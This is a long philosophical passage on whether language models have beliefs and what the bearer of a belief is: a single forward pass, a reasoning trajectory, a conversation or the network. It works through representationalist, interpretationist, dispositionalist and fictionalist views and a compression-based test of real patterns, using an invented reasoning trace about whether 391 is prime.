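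Other replies accept the example. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour and not because of its internal processes. If so, a behaviourist could agree with Block's verdict. Someone who applies Dennett's criterion literally could say that Blockhead does have beliefs, since the intentional stance predicts what it will do. This is consistent but hard to accept, because the builders did the thinking behind each reply. Lewis's version of interpretationism can avoid this conclusion more easily, since his interpreter may use facts about internal mechanisms to deny that the machine has beliefs. But an interpretationist who does this has conceded much of what Block argued for.

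Language models are not literally Blockheads. Millière and Buckner point out that the models memorize some training text word for word, but that their capacity to do so is limited and they also produce text that is not in the training data. Blockhead is therefore a reason to check what happens inside language models before crediting them with the reasoning that their traces seem to contain, though not a direct reason to deny them beliefs.

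### The chess program and its queen

Blockhead is a case of the right behaviour without the right internal states. Dennett described a chess program that seems to have a belief, though none of its internal states carries that belief's content. A designer said of a rival's program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early", which was useful to know when playing against it. The program contained many explicit representations, but none meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". The habit resulted from how the rest of the program worked.

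Representationalists have long accepted that we have more beliefs than stored symbols. A person can believe of every number that it is smaller than its successor without storing a separate sentence for each one. Representationalists can say that a person has a limited set of core beliefs, each with its own representation, and that the rest are tacit because they follow easily from the core. This works well for the beliefs about numbers, but it doesn't fit the chess program. The advice about the queen described what the program tended to do and didn't follow from any statements the program had stored.

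Fodor's reply fits the case better. He distinguished the contents that a thinker reasons with from the rules that take the thinker from one content to the next. Only the contents need symbols. The rules couldn't all have symbols, since a thinker would need a further rule to apply each one, and another to apply that. The program explicitly represented the pieces and the possible moves, and its rules led it to bring its queen out early. On this reply, the designer's remark is a convenient description of a habit, and the program didn't literally have the belief.

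A reasoning model that always tries small divisors first might be similar. We could say it thinks small divisors are worth trying first, but a representationalist could treat this as a habit too. The belief that 391 is not prime is different, because it is supposed to arise at a certain point in the reasoning and lead to the answer. If the model believes it in Fodor's sense, some internal state has to carry that content.

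### What to look for in a language model

Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions on representation from different philosophical theories. Each calls for a different kind of evidence:

- Information: the activations carry information about the world. To test this, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that sees only the activations, to read off some feature.
- Causal efficacy: the state affects the output. Researchers edit it and check whether the output changes as expected. After "I ate these", for example, changing a plural representation to a singular one should make "apple" more likely than "apples".
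- Folk-psychological reasoning: the state's effects resemble ordinary reasoning. The evidence for this is whether the model applies what it represents consistently, including in situations that are new to it.
- Structure: relations among the states mirror relations among the things they represent. One can compare the activations for colour words with human judgements of how similar the colours are.
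- Selection: something like evolution produced the state because of the information it carries. This requires looking at what training rewarded.

The second condition is needed because a probe can give the right answer even when the model doesn't represent it. If the activations preserved only the digits of 391, a powerful enough probe could learn to compute from them whether the number is prime.

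Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models meet all five conditions, but add that some conditions come in degrees and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may partly meet some of them. Meeting all five is also not enough for belief. For example, a model could represent 391 as prime because a user asked it to imagine that 391 was prime.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask whether a model internally marks sentences as true or false, perhaps with some level of confidence, and uses the mark to determine its output. They propose four standards that such a representation can meet to varying degrees.

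A candidate belief representation is accurate if it is mostly right where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. Researchers test this with sentences whose truth is settled and which the model should know about. But most settled truths are also widely believed and easy to check online, so a probe might detect one of those features instead of truth.

Coherence means that the marks fit together. A model that marks "391 is prime" as true should mark "391 is not prime" as false, and rephrasing a sentence shouldn't change its mark. The method should also work on combinations, such as "391 is not prime and Paris is in France". Herrmann and Levinstein report that adding "not" to sentences was enough to make earlier probes for truth go wrong. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. For example, a model should mark exactly one of "the Milky Way has an even number of stars"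 and "the Milky Way has an odd number of stars" as true. But coherence alone is not enough, because marks that track what most Westerners believe can also be fairly coherent.

Uniformity means that one method of reading the marks works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Researchers can test for it by developing the method on some subjects and trying it on others.

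The standard of use requires a model's internal representations to guide its output in the way beliefs should. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model choosing between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, it should start to recommend the newspaper. This standard is the hardest to test, because what a belief leads to depends on the system's goals. Honest and deceitful systems both do better with true beliefs, but act on them differently.

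The accuracy and uniformity standards partly reflect what is useful to researchers. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement and accept that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would in some sense have beliefs. They also consider requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones, since a model that learned from misleading text could reasonably believe many falsehoods. They reject this because reasonableness is much harder to test. A model that fails on accuracy or uniformity might therefore still have beliefs that current methods would miss.

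Millière and Buckner describe a test for error that fits these standards well. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If a probe shows that the activations represented the subject as plural, and editing them to represent it as singular corrects the verb, that is some evidence that the model misrepresented the subject. One could apply the same test to the opening of the invented trace. If the model writes "391 looks prime" because it represents 391 as prime, changing that representation should make the sentence less likely. If the activations already represent 391 as composite, the sentence needs another explanation.

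### Whether the state answers to truth

A state could carry information and guide the output without being a belief. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are Language Models Rational?* that beliefs are supposed to be true and are judged by that standard. A daydream about running a restaurant kitchen can be false without being defective, but a false belief that one runs the kitchen is defective even if it makes the believer a more confident cook.

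They argue that a model trained only to predict text has no states to which this standard applies. Its states are good or bad depending on how well they help it capture the training data. The model might build an accurate picture of the world to do this, but a simpler, false picture would be better if it predicted the text better. Further training can change this by rewarding truthful answers. Connecting the model to a camera might also change it, as might choosing training texts because they are true, but it wouldn't be enough for the texts to merely happen to be true.

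Testing for this means examining what the model was trained for as well as its activations. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, as a weakness in their proposal, that human feedback may reward what raters think is true. Training on arithmetic can be tied more closely to truth, because software can check the model's answer about 391. Even then, training rewards correct answers, and showing that an internal state acquires truth as its own standard requires a further argument.

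### A state in a pass and a belief of the pass

Goldstein and Levinstein think the question of belief is easier to settle for representationalists than for interpretationists, since researchers can inspect everything inside a language model. But finding the right internal state doesn't settle what the believer is. Fodor defines belief as a relation $R$ between a believer and a symbol. The believer is obvious when the definition is applied to an animal, but with a reasoning model it could be a single pass, the trajectory or the network, and the definition alone doesn't determine which of them bears $R$ to the symbol.

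Herrmann and Levinstein's standards don't quite support attributing beliefs to a single pass, even though they concern beliefs at a particular time. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that requirements on how beliefs fit together at one time are less controversial than requirements on how they change. If the pass that runs after "So 391 is" contains a state of the right kind, and that state raises the probability of "not", one could say that the pass briefly believes that 391 is not prime. But a researcher who checks for coherence compares the network's response to a sentence with its response to the negation, and these are usually different passes. Uniformity also requires many passes. The standards therefore apply to the network's way of representing truth, and a single pass shows only one instance of it.

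On the other reading, a belief has to be something a system can store, update and use in later steps, which a single pass cannot do. An argument by Grace Helton, which Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, supports the requirement that beliefs can be updated. Helton holds that believers ought to revise their beliefs when they get strong evidence against them, and that nobody ought to do what they cannot do, so a state that cannot change in response to evidence isn't a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that language models can learn from what is in their context even though their weights are fixed. In the trace, the model can give up its first impression once it has found that 17 × 23 = 391. That takes more than one pass, because the pass that produced the first impression ended before the product appeared.

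A pass over a long prompt is a partial exception. The network processes all the prompt's tokens at once, and its vectors for later tokens can reflect evidence that appears after the earlier tokens. If the user had written out the divisions, one pass could represent both the first impression and the correction. But it could keep the result for the next question only through the keys and values it leaves for later passes.

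Those who attribute beliefs to single passes could object that a belief doesn't have to be used. Someone who notices a fire and faints a second later still believed there was a fire. Similarly, a state in one pass might have the role of a belief because later passes would use its results, even if the user stops the model before they run. This seems right, but it supports attributing the state to a system larger than the pass. The person's brief state counts as a belief because of what it would have done in the rest of their mind, and whether the state in the pass counts as one likewise depends on a system that would keep and use its results.

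Millikan's account gives another reason to look beyond a single forward pass. Developers often reward reasoning models for the final answer alone. The function of a state halfway through a trace then depends on what such states contributed, during training, to answers many passes later. The state could still occur within one pass, but its content would depend on its role in whole trajectories.

So the second reading is better supported, because the relation $R$ in Fodor's definition includes effects on later inference and action. This reading counts against treating the single pass as the believer, but it doesn't establish that the trajectory is the believer. The result about 391 stays in the context for the rest of the conversation, while the weights store facts such as the capital of France for every conversation. A representationalist who identifies the believer by where its beliefs are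 stored and used could therefore attribute the first belief to the conversation and the second to the model, much as an interpretationist might.

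## Positions that take neither side

Some philosophers explain belief without relying on an interpreter or an inner symbol. Others set aside whether language models really believe anything, or deny that they do. These positions locate the belief about 391 in different places, and some don't locate it anywhere.

### Belief as a profile of dispositions

Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as a believer would. The logician Ruth Barcan Marcus, for example, explained belief as a disposition to act as if something were so. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a dispositionalist should therefore ask whether a language agent (a program that uses a language model to pursue goals) has the overall dispositions of something that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires.

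In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel treats a belief as a set of dispositions to act, have experiences and draw conclusions. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them and think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. Schwitzgebel holds that there is nothing more to having the belief than having such dispositions, just as there is nothing more to being an extravert than acting and feeling like one.

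He argues mainly that we care what people believe because we want to know what they would do, feel and infer, and that we rarely care about the architecture behind it. Suppose Trina believes plaid dungarees are hideous, and Jordan has the same dispositions but a different architecture, so we say Jordan only "schmelieves" it. We would soon want a word for what the two have in common, and we would use it more than "believes" or "schmelieves".

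Interpretationists who follow Dennett or Davidson also disregard architecture. But they consider only behaviour and surroundings, whereas Schwitzgebel's dispositional profile for a belief includes feelings of surprise and inner speech. They also look for the whole set of beliefs and desires that makes best sense of a system, while a dispositionalist can compare the system with the profile for a single belief.

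A model can have only part of the profile. Suppose it says that 391 is not prime whenever the user asks, but later in the same conversation puts 391 in a list of primes. An interpretationist would look for other beliefs that explain the slip. Schwitzgebel can call this an in-between case, in which there is no further fact about whether the model believes that 391 is not prime. He thinks a system without any conscious experience could be an in-between believer at best, so for machines he defines "belief*", which leaves experience out. A model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it would consistently say so when asked, and would often say so when that is relevant to something else it is writing.

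On this account, the pattern of dispositions has to hold across a wide variety of situations, so the belief again belongs most naturally to the network with the text in its context, rather than to a single forward pass or a whole trajectory. The network might have had the same dispositions without writing a reasoning trace if the user had pasted "17 × 23 = 391" into the conversation.

Critics such as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum consider this approach unscientific because it ignores the mechanisms that produce the dispositions. Schwitzgebel replies that studying those mechanisms yields a science of humans or mammals, whereas a general account of belief should also cover aliens and machines. *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* adds that representationalists face a "Problem of Causal Specification", since they have to say which representations play the causal role. In the trace,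 for example, the conclusion might come from a state meaning that 17 × 23 = 391, one meaning that 17 divides 391, or one meaning that 391 has a factor below 20.

This problem is less serious for a network than for a brain, because researchers can edit its activations and see what changes. Schwitzgebel wrote in the blog post *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016) that he would abandon dispositionalism if we ever found the architectural structure that a person has when they believe something. A separate problem for belief* is that Blockhead, which only looks up its replies, would have belief* about everything a person can discuss in an hour.

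### Quasi-belief

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that the systems we talk to are quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief that P if it can be appropriately interpreted, from its behaviour, as believing that P. Interpretationists, whom he calls interpretivists, define belief itself this way. Chalmers uses the definition only for the new term "quasi-belief", an approach he calls quasi-interpretivism. People who think belief requires something more, as he says most philosophers do, can therefore still use the term to predict and explain what a model does.

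Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that quasi-beliefs are too easy to attribute. Chalmers admits that they are easy to attribute and that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the shape of the apartment. Congdon adds that ELIZA would quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, although the difference between ELIZA and a language model doesn't feel like one of degree. He thinks philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a model has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs.

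The complaint is fair if someone offers quasi-beliefs as evidence of beliefs, because Blockhead has plenty of quasi-beliefs. It has less force against Chalmers, who uses the term to postpone the question of whether a system has beliefs. The term also still lets us describe how much more there is to interpret in a reasoning model than in a vacuum cleaner, which has only a few quasi-beliefs, all about one apartment.

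Congdon also objects that a single instruction to play a villain can invert a model's quasi-beliefs, which makes them look more like predictions tied to a context than psychological states. But an interpreter who can see the instruction can instead treat the villain's lines as acting. The question is then whether the villain or the system behind it has the quasi-beliefs, as with the model that plays a bad mathematician.

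Since Chalmers borrows the interpretationist definition, the interpretationist arguments against the single pass also apply to quasi-beliefs. Chalmers ties quasi-agents to the memory threads of conversations. Congdon doubts that anything so continuous exists, and suggests that if there are threads, they exist at the level of single tokens. He points out that engineers could in principle switch between two models at every token, and expects that the text would still be coherent. However, this example is evidence against attributing quasi-beliefs to single tokens. If the alternating models produced the trace about 391, an interpreter could ascribe a quasi-belief based on the whole text, but not based on any one token.

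### Logging a system's attitudes

Quasi-beliefs depend only on behaviour. In the earlier *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers proposes a research programme that also uses internal facts. It aims to work out a system's propositional attitudes, such as its beliefs, goals and degrees of confidence, from its weights, activations, inputs, outputs, history and relevant facts about its environment.

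Knowing which concepts are active in a system isn't enough to establish what it believes. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the content could be "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the full content isn't enough either, because a system can represent that 391 is prime as something it judges true, something it wants, or something it supposes in order to derive a contradiction.

Chalmers wants researchers to be able to attribute propositional attitudes to AI systems without first settling whether those systems have minds. He therefore allows for generalized propositional attitudes, which a system can have without having a mind. For example, a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of 70, whether or not it believes or wants anything.

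The long-term challenge he sets is "thought logging", building a system that lists another system's attitudes over time. His own miniature example is about a chess program. A log for the invented trace might look like this, with invented numbers:

> Judgement (credence 0.6): 391 is prime.
> Goal: find a number that divides 391.
> Judgement (credence 0.99): 17 × 23 = 391.
> Judgement (credence 0.99): 391 is not prime.

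No log could be complete, since anything that believes P arguably also believes "P or Q" for every Q. Chalmers suggests recording only active judgements or the most significant attitudes. An ideal log would also record reasons, by linking each attitude to the earlier ones that helped form it. In this example, the link from the third line to the fourth would connect different passes, so if each pass were a separate thinker, one thinker would be drawing a conclusion from another's premise. The four lines are more naturally treated as attitudes of one system at different times, but that system could be the trajectory or something larger.

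A reasoning trace looks like a thought log that the model has already written. It consists of sentences, so it needs no decoding, and it sometimes mentions goals and probabilities. Chalmers sees three limitations: traces often misrepresent the process that produced the answer, they probably leave out important attitudes, and they are only useful for models that reason in writing. For any other model, a written chain of thought would play no part in producing the answer, so it is even less clear why it should reflect the model's internal processing.

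One objection to the whole programme is that belief and desire are crude categories from everyday psychology and may fit AI systems even worse than they fit us. Patricia and Paul Churchland have long argued that these categories are crude. Chalmers replies that it is hard to explain either humans or AI systems without something like goals and models of the world, and that researchers can refine the categories as they go. This seems right, but the refined categories might not include anything we would call belief. Chalmers also acknowledges that no broad and reliable techniques for thought logging exist yet.

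### Chatbots as fictional characters

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, tries to explain how people can learn from chatbots' text if it is meaningless. According to the standard theories, words are meaningful because speakers intend to communicate, follow conventions or have the right causal connections to what they talk about. Mallory thinks current chatbots meet none of these conditions. He proposes that their text is literally meaningless but has meaning within a game of make-believe. If an actor stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience imagines a dagger, regardless of what the banana farmer intended. Similarly, a user can imagine that the chatbot has asserted something, although nobody has.

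The best argument for this view is that it explains how people use chatbots without implying that those people are deluded. ELIZA's inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, was alarmed when his secretary, who had watched him develop the program, asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. Mallory doubts that she took it for an intelligent being. If she had, she would presumably have worried about switching the computer off at night. It is more likely that she was playing along, as people do when they cry at the theatre, and wanted privacy while writing about personal matters. Make-believe can also be informative. We "ask" a pocket calculator for a sum and trust its "answer" because its outputs reliably match the results of arithmetic.

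On this view, it is true in the fiction that the chatbot believes 391 is not prime. The believer is a character, which need not be identical to a pass, a trajectory or even a model. Mallory notes that Siri remained the same character while its developers changed the software. He treats what a network's internal states represent as a separate question, since one can think that a parrot's brain represents things without thinking that its speech means anything. A fictionalist about chatbots can therefore accept that the activations in one pass represent 391 as composite.

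Fictionalism works less well for reasoning traces, because often nobody reads them. Make-believe needs someone who imagines, but the model's later forward passes use "17 × 23 = 391" whether or not a user imagines anything. If the trace helps produce the right answer, it does so through the network's processing, and fictionalism leaves open whether this processing involves belief.

### Shevlin's three frameworks

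Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, compares three views of language models, as mindless machines, as mere roleplayers, and as minimal cognitive agents. The roleplayer view is close to fictionalism. It allows us to use words like "believes" to describe the role a model plays, but denies that they are literally true of the model. Shevlin adapts this view from work by Shanahan and colleagues, who recommend role play as a way of talking about models and avoid strong claims about whether models have minds.

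Role play explains some strange outputs well. When Anthropic had an instance of its model Claude run a vending machine, Claude announced that it would wear a blue blazer and a red tie to deliver goods to customers. But Shevlin thinks the comparison with acting is incomplete. A character in a play sounds angry because a real actor intends it to. If no one with real beliefs is behind a chatbot's role, something else has to explain why ascribing beliefs predicts the chatbot's behaviour so well.

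The most obvious explanation for a model's coherence, other than beliefs, is its training on human text. Shevlin compares the result to exquisite corpse, a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a story after seeing only a fragment of it, so that the story makes sense but has no single author. He thinks the comparison fits early models better than current assistants, which keep a stable persona, take in new information and work with other agents. But developers produced much of that stability through further training, so beliefs may not be the only remaining explanation.

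Shevlin is more sympathetic to the third view, that models have beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps little else. This view relies on a distinction between deep and shallow concepts. Mental imagery is a deep concept, because it depends on how the mind does something. People with aphantasia report little or no imagery but can still work out how an object would look when rotated, and we say they do this without imagery. Belief is shallower, because we usually ascribe it from stable behaviour.

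Fodor would deny that belief is shallow in this sense. Shevlin answers that whether it is shallow depends on what we want to explain. The light-sensitive cells of vertebrates work differently from those of insects, which matters for a theory of vertebrate vision but not for a theory of vision in general. A theory of belief could similarly cover only humans, or humans and language models together, although he admits the search for what the two share might fail.

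If the criteria for belief are too liberal, chess computers will also meet them. Shevlin therefore suggests treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, such as responsiveness to evidence, use in inference and emotional weight. Some human beliefs already need to be described this way. For example, people with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a relative, but don't revise their other beliefs to fit.

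We could also use these dimensions to compare possible bearers of belief. A single pass would score low on responsiveness to evidence, and the network with the conversation in its context would score higher. Shevlin notes that much of what models pick up from users lasts only as long as the context window (the text a model can take into account), or is tied to a user's account if the system has a memory. Such beliefs would last only slightly longer than a single trajectory.

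### Denying that language models believe

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns that the better these models imitate human language, the more we are tempted to see them as like us, and that philosophically loaded words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" add to the temptation. This is a reason to use such words carefully, but it isn't by itself a reason to think that they are false of language models.

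The usual argument for the stronger claim is that language models only predict the next token. Shevlin replies that a complex system can have correct explanations at several levels. The firing of nerve cells in the skin explains how people detect temperature, and people still notice that it's cold. The argument also doesn't show that the whole process only assigns probabilities to next tokens, even though every pass in the trace does only that. Similarly, we can't conclude from what a single nerve cell does that a person cannot notice the cold.

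*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) goes further and argues that our everyday practice of ascribing mental states gives us some reason to accept that language models have them. This reason applies only to undemanding states such as knowledge, belief and desire, and other evidence can outweigh it. It is weaker than it would be for animals because, as Shevlin points out, developers design these systems to seem human.

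The philosophers Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argue that ChatGPT doesn't think because it isn't rational. Their argument, in outline, is that anything that thinks responds correctly to its evidence, and that ChatGPT would not do so even if it could think. The first premise needs qualifying, since people often respond badly to evidence and still think. If thinking only requires some capacity to respond to evidence, the model in the invented trace seems to show that capacity when it gives up its first impression. Someone who accepts the argument could reply that a model's evidence is only about text, so it has no evidence about numbers to respond to. This reply is less convincing for arithmetic than for snails or capital cities, because the written calculation "17 × 23 = 391" is itself evidence that 391 is not prime, for anyone who can do the multiplication.

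### Whether the concept gives a verdict

All these positions may require the concept of belief to be more precise than it is. We normally apply it to humans, and the same person sees the evidence, draws the conclusion, remembers it and acts on it. In a reasoning model, different passes may do these things, and the network and the text both help to retain the conclusion. The concept might never have determined whether the passes, the network or the text should count as the believer.

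Chalmers thinks there are several notions of belief, and that disputes about which one is really belief are at least partly verbal. Shevlin quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that whether a computer can think is no more interesting than whether a submarine can swim. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but hesitate to say that submarines swim, and this choice of words makes no difference to fluid mechanics. Shevlin largely agrees, but adds that the everyday words matter in their own right, for instance when a court must decide whether a model deceived someone deliberately.

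The indeterminacy is also limited. However we use "belief", there is a fact about whether the activations after "So 391 is" carry the content that 391 is not prime, and about whether changing them would change the next token. Vague concepts can also have clear cases. There may be no exact number of hairs that separates being bald from not being bald, but someone with a full head of hair isn't bald. Similarly, our concept of belief might not settle whether beliefs belong to the trajectory or the conversation, but still exclude the single pass, which cannot keep its result.

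## The size of the unit to interpret: real patterns in a reasoning process

Everyday usage may not settle whether the trajectory or the conversation believes that 391 is not prime, but interpretationists have a more exact test, which Dennett proposed for deciding whether a pattern is really present in some data. Since he takes beliefs to be patterns in behaviour, we can apply the test to units of different sizes, from a single pass to everything a model writes in all its conversations.

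### Noisy dots and short descriptions

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defends what he calls a mild realism about beliefs. He compares them to centres of gravity, which are abstract points that are useful in physics. His "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, is just as well defined but useless.

To explain what makes a pattern real, he prints six frames of dots, all made by the same program. The program prints ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones to form five black squares, and adds random noise. The squares are obvious with 1 per cent noise and still easy to see with 25 per cent, but no trace of them is left with 50 per cent.

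Suppose we want to send someone an exact copy of a frame. We can always describe it dot by dot, which takes one bit (a single yes or no) per dot, or 900 bits in total. Dennett calls this description the bit map. For a clean frame, it is shorter to send the rule and then the exceptions. If a fraction $e$ of $N$ dots break the rule at random, the best code for the exceptions needs about $N\,H(e)$ bits on average, where

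$$H(e)=e\log_2\frac{1}{e}+(1-e)\log_2\frac{1}{1-e}.$$

This comes to about 73 bits with 1 per cent noise, 730 with 25 per cent and 900 with 50 per cent. Stating the rule takes a few more bits, so the rule saves nothing in the noisiest frame. Dennett defines a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone can find that description.

A short description may leave much of the data unexplained as noise, while a more accurate one may be harder to use. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on what comes next in a series. Jones uses a simple rule and allows for many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to do more work for each prediction. Dennett concludes that both patterns are real if both bettors get rich.

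### From cells to chess moves

Dennett's next example is the Game of Life, which John Conway invented. It runs on a grid of square cells, each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell is off. This rule determines everything that happens on the grid. Some groups of cells, called gliders, travel across the grid, and others, called eaters, destroy gliders. Someone who knows about gliders and eaters can predict a great deal without applying the rule to each cell, though the predictions can be wrong if stray debris gets in the way.

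A large enough arrangement of cells can carry out any computation, including playing chess against itself. To predict its next move by applying the rule, we might have to follow a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. If we treat it as a chess player, we only have to work out what a good move would be. Similarly, we could predict a trajectory by calculating all its activations, or by supposing that the model wants to know whether 391 is prime.

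Dennett accepts that two interpreters may find different patterns in the same behaviour. In his example, Brown and Jones mostly agree about what Ella believes and wants, but only Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself. Even if Brown is right, his interpretation isn't necessarily better, because Jones may be right in other cases and both expected some errors. If both do well in the long run and neither can learn anything from his mistakes, Dennett holds that no deeper fact settles what Ella really believes. Davidson compares rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give the same temperature in different numbers. Dennett's view is more radical, since his two interpreters make different predictions.

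### What an ascription about 391 saves

Suppose a model has written the trace about 391, and with that trace in its context we ask it 1,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers depend on whether 391 is prime. For example, can 391 tiles fill a rectangle more than one tile wide? Does 391 have exactly two divisors? Can a teacher split 391 pupils into several equal teams of more than one pupil? Suppose also that about half of the model's answers are "yes", and that we want to send the answers to someone who already has the questions.

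Without any ascription, the answers take 1,000 bits. Suppose that "believes 391 is not prime" predicts 95 per cent of them. The exceptions then take

$$1000\,H(0.05)=1000\left(0.05\log_2\frac{1}{0.05}+0.95\log_2\frac{1}{0.95}\right)\approx 286\text{ bits}.$$

The ascription has 25 characters, which take 200 bits at 8 bits each. This brings the total to 486 bits, less than half the length of the bit map. The recipient also has to know some arithmetic, assume that the model wants to answer truthfully, and know how to work out answers from beliefs and desires. Stating all this would take far more than the 514 bits saved. The saving is real only because the same background knowledge serves for many other ascriptions.

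The questions have to vary because a belief should do more than predict one phrase. If all 1,000 questions were "Is 391 prime?", the description "says no" would predict the answers just as well in fewer characters. When half the answers are "yes", "says no" is right only half the time and saves no characters. The belief covers questions about tiles, divisors and teams, while a description of the model's verbal habits would need a separate clause for each.

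The description "answers arithmetic questions correctly" is harder to rule out, since it predicts the same answers without mentioning a belief about 391. A false belief would make a better test. Suppose the model had stopped at "391 looks prime" and then given wrong answers about tiles, divisors and teams that would be right if 391 were prime. We could predict those errors from a belief that 391 is prime, but not from general competence at arithmetic.

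### Four grains

Ascribing a belief to a single pass adds more bits to the pass's description than it saves. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 16 bits, so an ascription that takes 200 bits to state can save at most about 16 bits on the output. The ascription also gives almost no information about the pass's other data, such as its thousands of activations.

A sentence such as "17 × 23 = 391" has more tokens, but still too few to justify the complexity that attributing beliefs adds. Beliefs that help explain why the model wrote it, such as the belief that 7 and 13 don't divide 391, come from earlier sentences. An interpreter who considers only this sentence misses the connection between a failed division and the next attempt.

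An interpreter of the whole trajectory can predict the general course of the trace by ascribing the goal of finding a divisor and a few beliefs that change along the way. The longer the trace, the more work this ascription saves. But an interpreter who considers only this trajectory misses what the model will do with the result when the user asks the next question.

A single belief ascribed to the model across conversations covers far more behaviour, but the ascription may be wrong more often. Suppose we ask the model 10,000 questions about 391. Half are in conversations that already contain the division, where the ascription predicts 95 per cent of the answers. The other half are in conversations without it, where the model is right only half the time.

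| Description | Bits for the answers | Bits for the description | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No ascription | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| The model believes it in every conversation | 8,490 | 200 | 8,690 |
| The model believes it once the division is in the text | 6,430 | 470 | 6,900 |

Both ascriptions are more efficient than the bit map, so even the crude one describes a real pattern. The restricted one does better, which suggests that this belief extends as far as the conversation.

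This doesn't show that the conversation is the believer. "Every trajectory after the division believes that 391 is not prime" is about as short and predicts the same answers. Because someone who attributes beliefs only to trajectories can state this generalization, they avoid the inefficiency Dennett finds in lists like "Alf is tall and Bill is tall." The compression test therefore measures how far a regularity extends but doesn't determine how many believers there are. We could even say that every later pass believes that 391 is not prime. To reject that, we need either the separate argument that a pass has no dispositions of its own or a preference for fewer believers.

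Patterns at different scales can also be real at the same time. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, gives the example of measurements of sea height. They show a large bulge at the equator due to the Earth's rotation, broad hills and valleys due to uneven gravity, and small local differences due to tides, winds and currents. The hills and valleys leave the sea around Iceland some 150 metres higher than around Sri Lanka. None of these patterns replaces the others. Similarly, the first impression that 391 is prime belongs to one part of one trajectory, and a belief ascription covering the whole conversation would leave it out.

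### Episodes within a trace

There is some evidence of patterns larger than a single token and smaller than a whole trajectory. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, adapted a theory that Alan Schoenfeld developed from recordings of students and mathematicians thinking aloud. They collected 410,991 sentences that 15 models wrote while solving 100 mathematics problems. They then used GPT-5 to sort the sentences into eight types of episode: reading the problem, analysing it, planning, carrying out a plan, exploring, verifying, monitoring progress and giving the answer. GPT-5 agreed with human annotators on 86 per cent of a test set of 7,067 sentences.

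The traces tended to follow the same course, with analysis and planning most common early, calculation peaking in the middle, and verification increasing towards the end. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used about 9 per cent of its tokens for exploring and 10 per cent for verifying. Qwen-2.5-32B, a model without reasoning training, used less than 1 per cent for exploring and about 3 per cent for verifying.

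The order of episodes was also correlated with whether the answer was right. In 500 traces from five reasoning models, moving from exploring to monitoring or back to analysis was associated with correct answers, while moving straight from exploring to the answer was associated with wrong ones. All the problems were mathematical, but the results suggest that a trace has structure that an interpreter would miss by looking only at tokens or only at the final answer.

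This is weak support for treating sentences as believers. An episode label records what kind of step a sentence takes, so "verifying" fits a check on 391 as well as a check on a triangle. When GPT-5 labelled a sentence, it saw the preceding text and labels, so even the type of step partly depended on context. The episodes look more like phases in one activity than a series of thinkers.

### One voice or several

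A trajectory could also contain several believers at once. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that reasoning models simulate a conversation between different perspectives. They had DeepSeek-R1, a second reasoning model and several ordinary chat models respond to 8,262 problems, then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to look for signs of conversation in the responses. After adjusting for length, they found that DeepSeek-R1's traces were about 35 percentage points more likely to contain questions and answers to them than those of DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base, and 21 points more likely to contain shifts in perspective.

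Gemini then estimated how many voices each trace contained, described their personalities and expertise, and assigned every word to one of them. It found five voices in a DeepSeek-R1 trace about a chemistry problem, including a sceptical checker and one that recalled similar reactions. To test this method, Kim and colleagues removed the speaker labels from 1,196 human debates. Gemini's estimates of the number of speakers had a correlation of 0.86 with the true numbers, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Gemini assigned 82 per cent of words to the right speaker in debates with two speakers and 69 per cent in debates with four.

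The debates all had at least two speakers, so this test doesn't show how the method would treat one person arguing with herself. Someone who says "It looks prime. Wait, 17 × 23 is 391" has changed her mind, although a transcript could divide the remarks between two people. *DialogueReason*, a 2025 proposal for training models to reason in dialogue, makes it easy to divide a model's reasoning in the same way. It suggests assigning the "Wait..." in an ordinary trace to a "reflection agent", and adds that one could also define analogy agents and counterexample agents.

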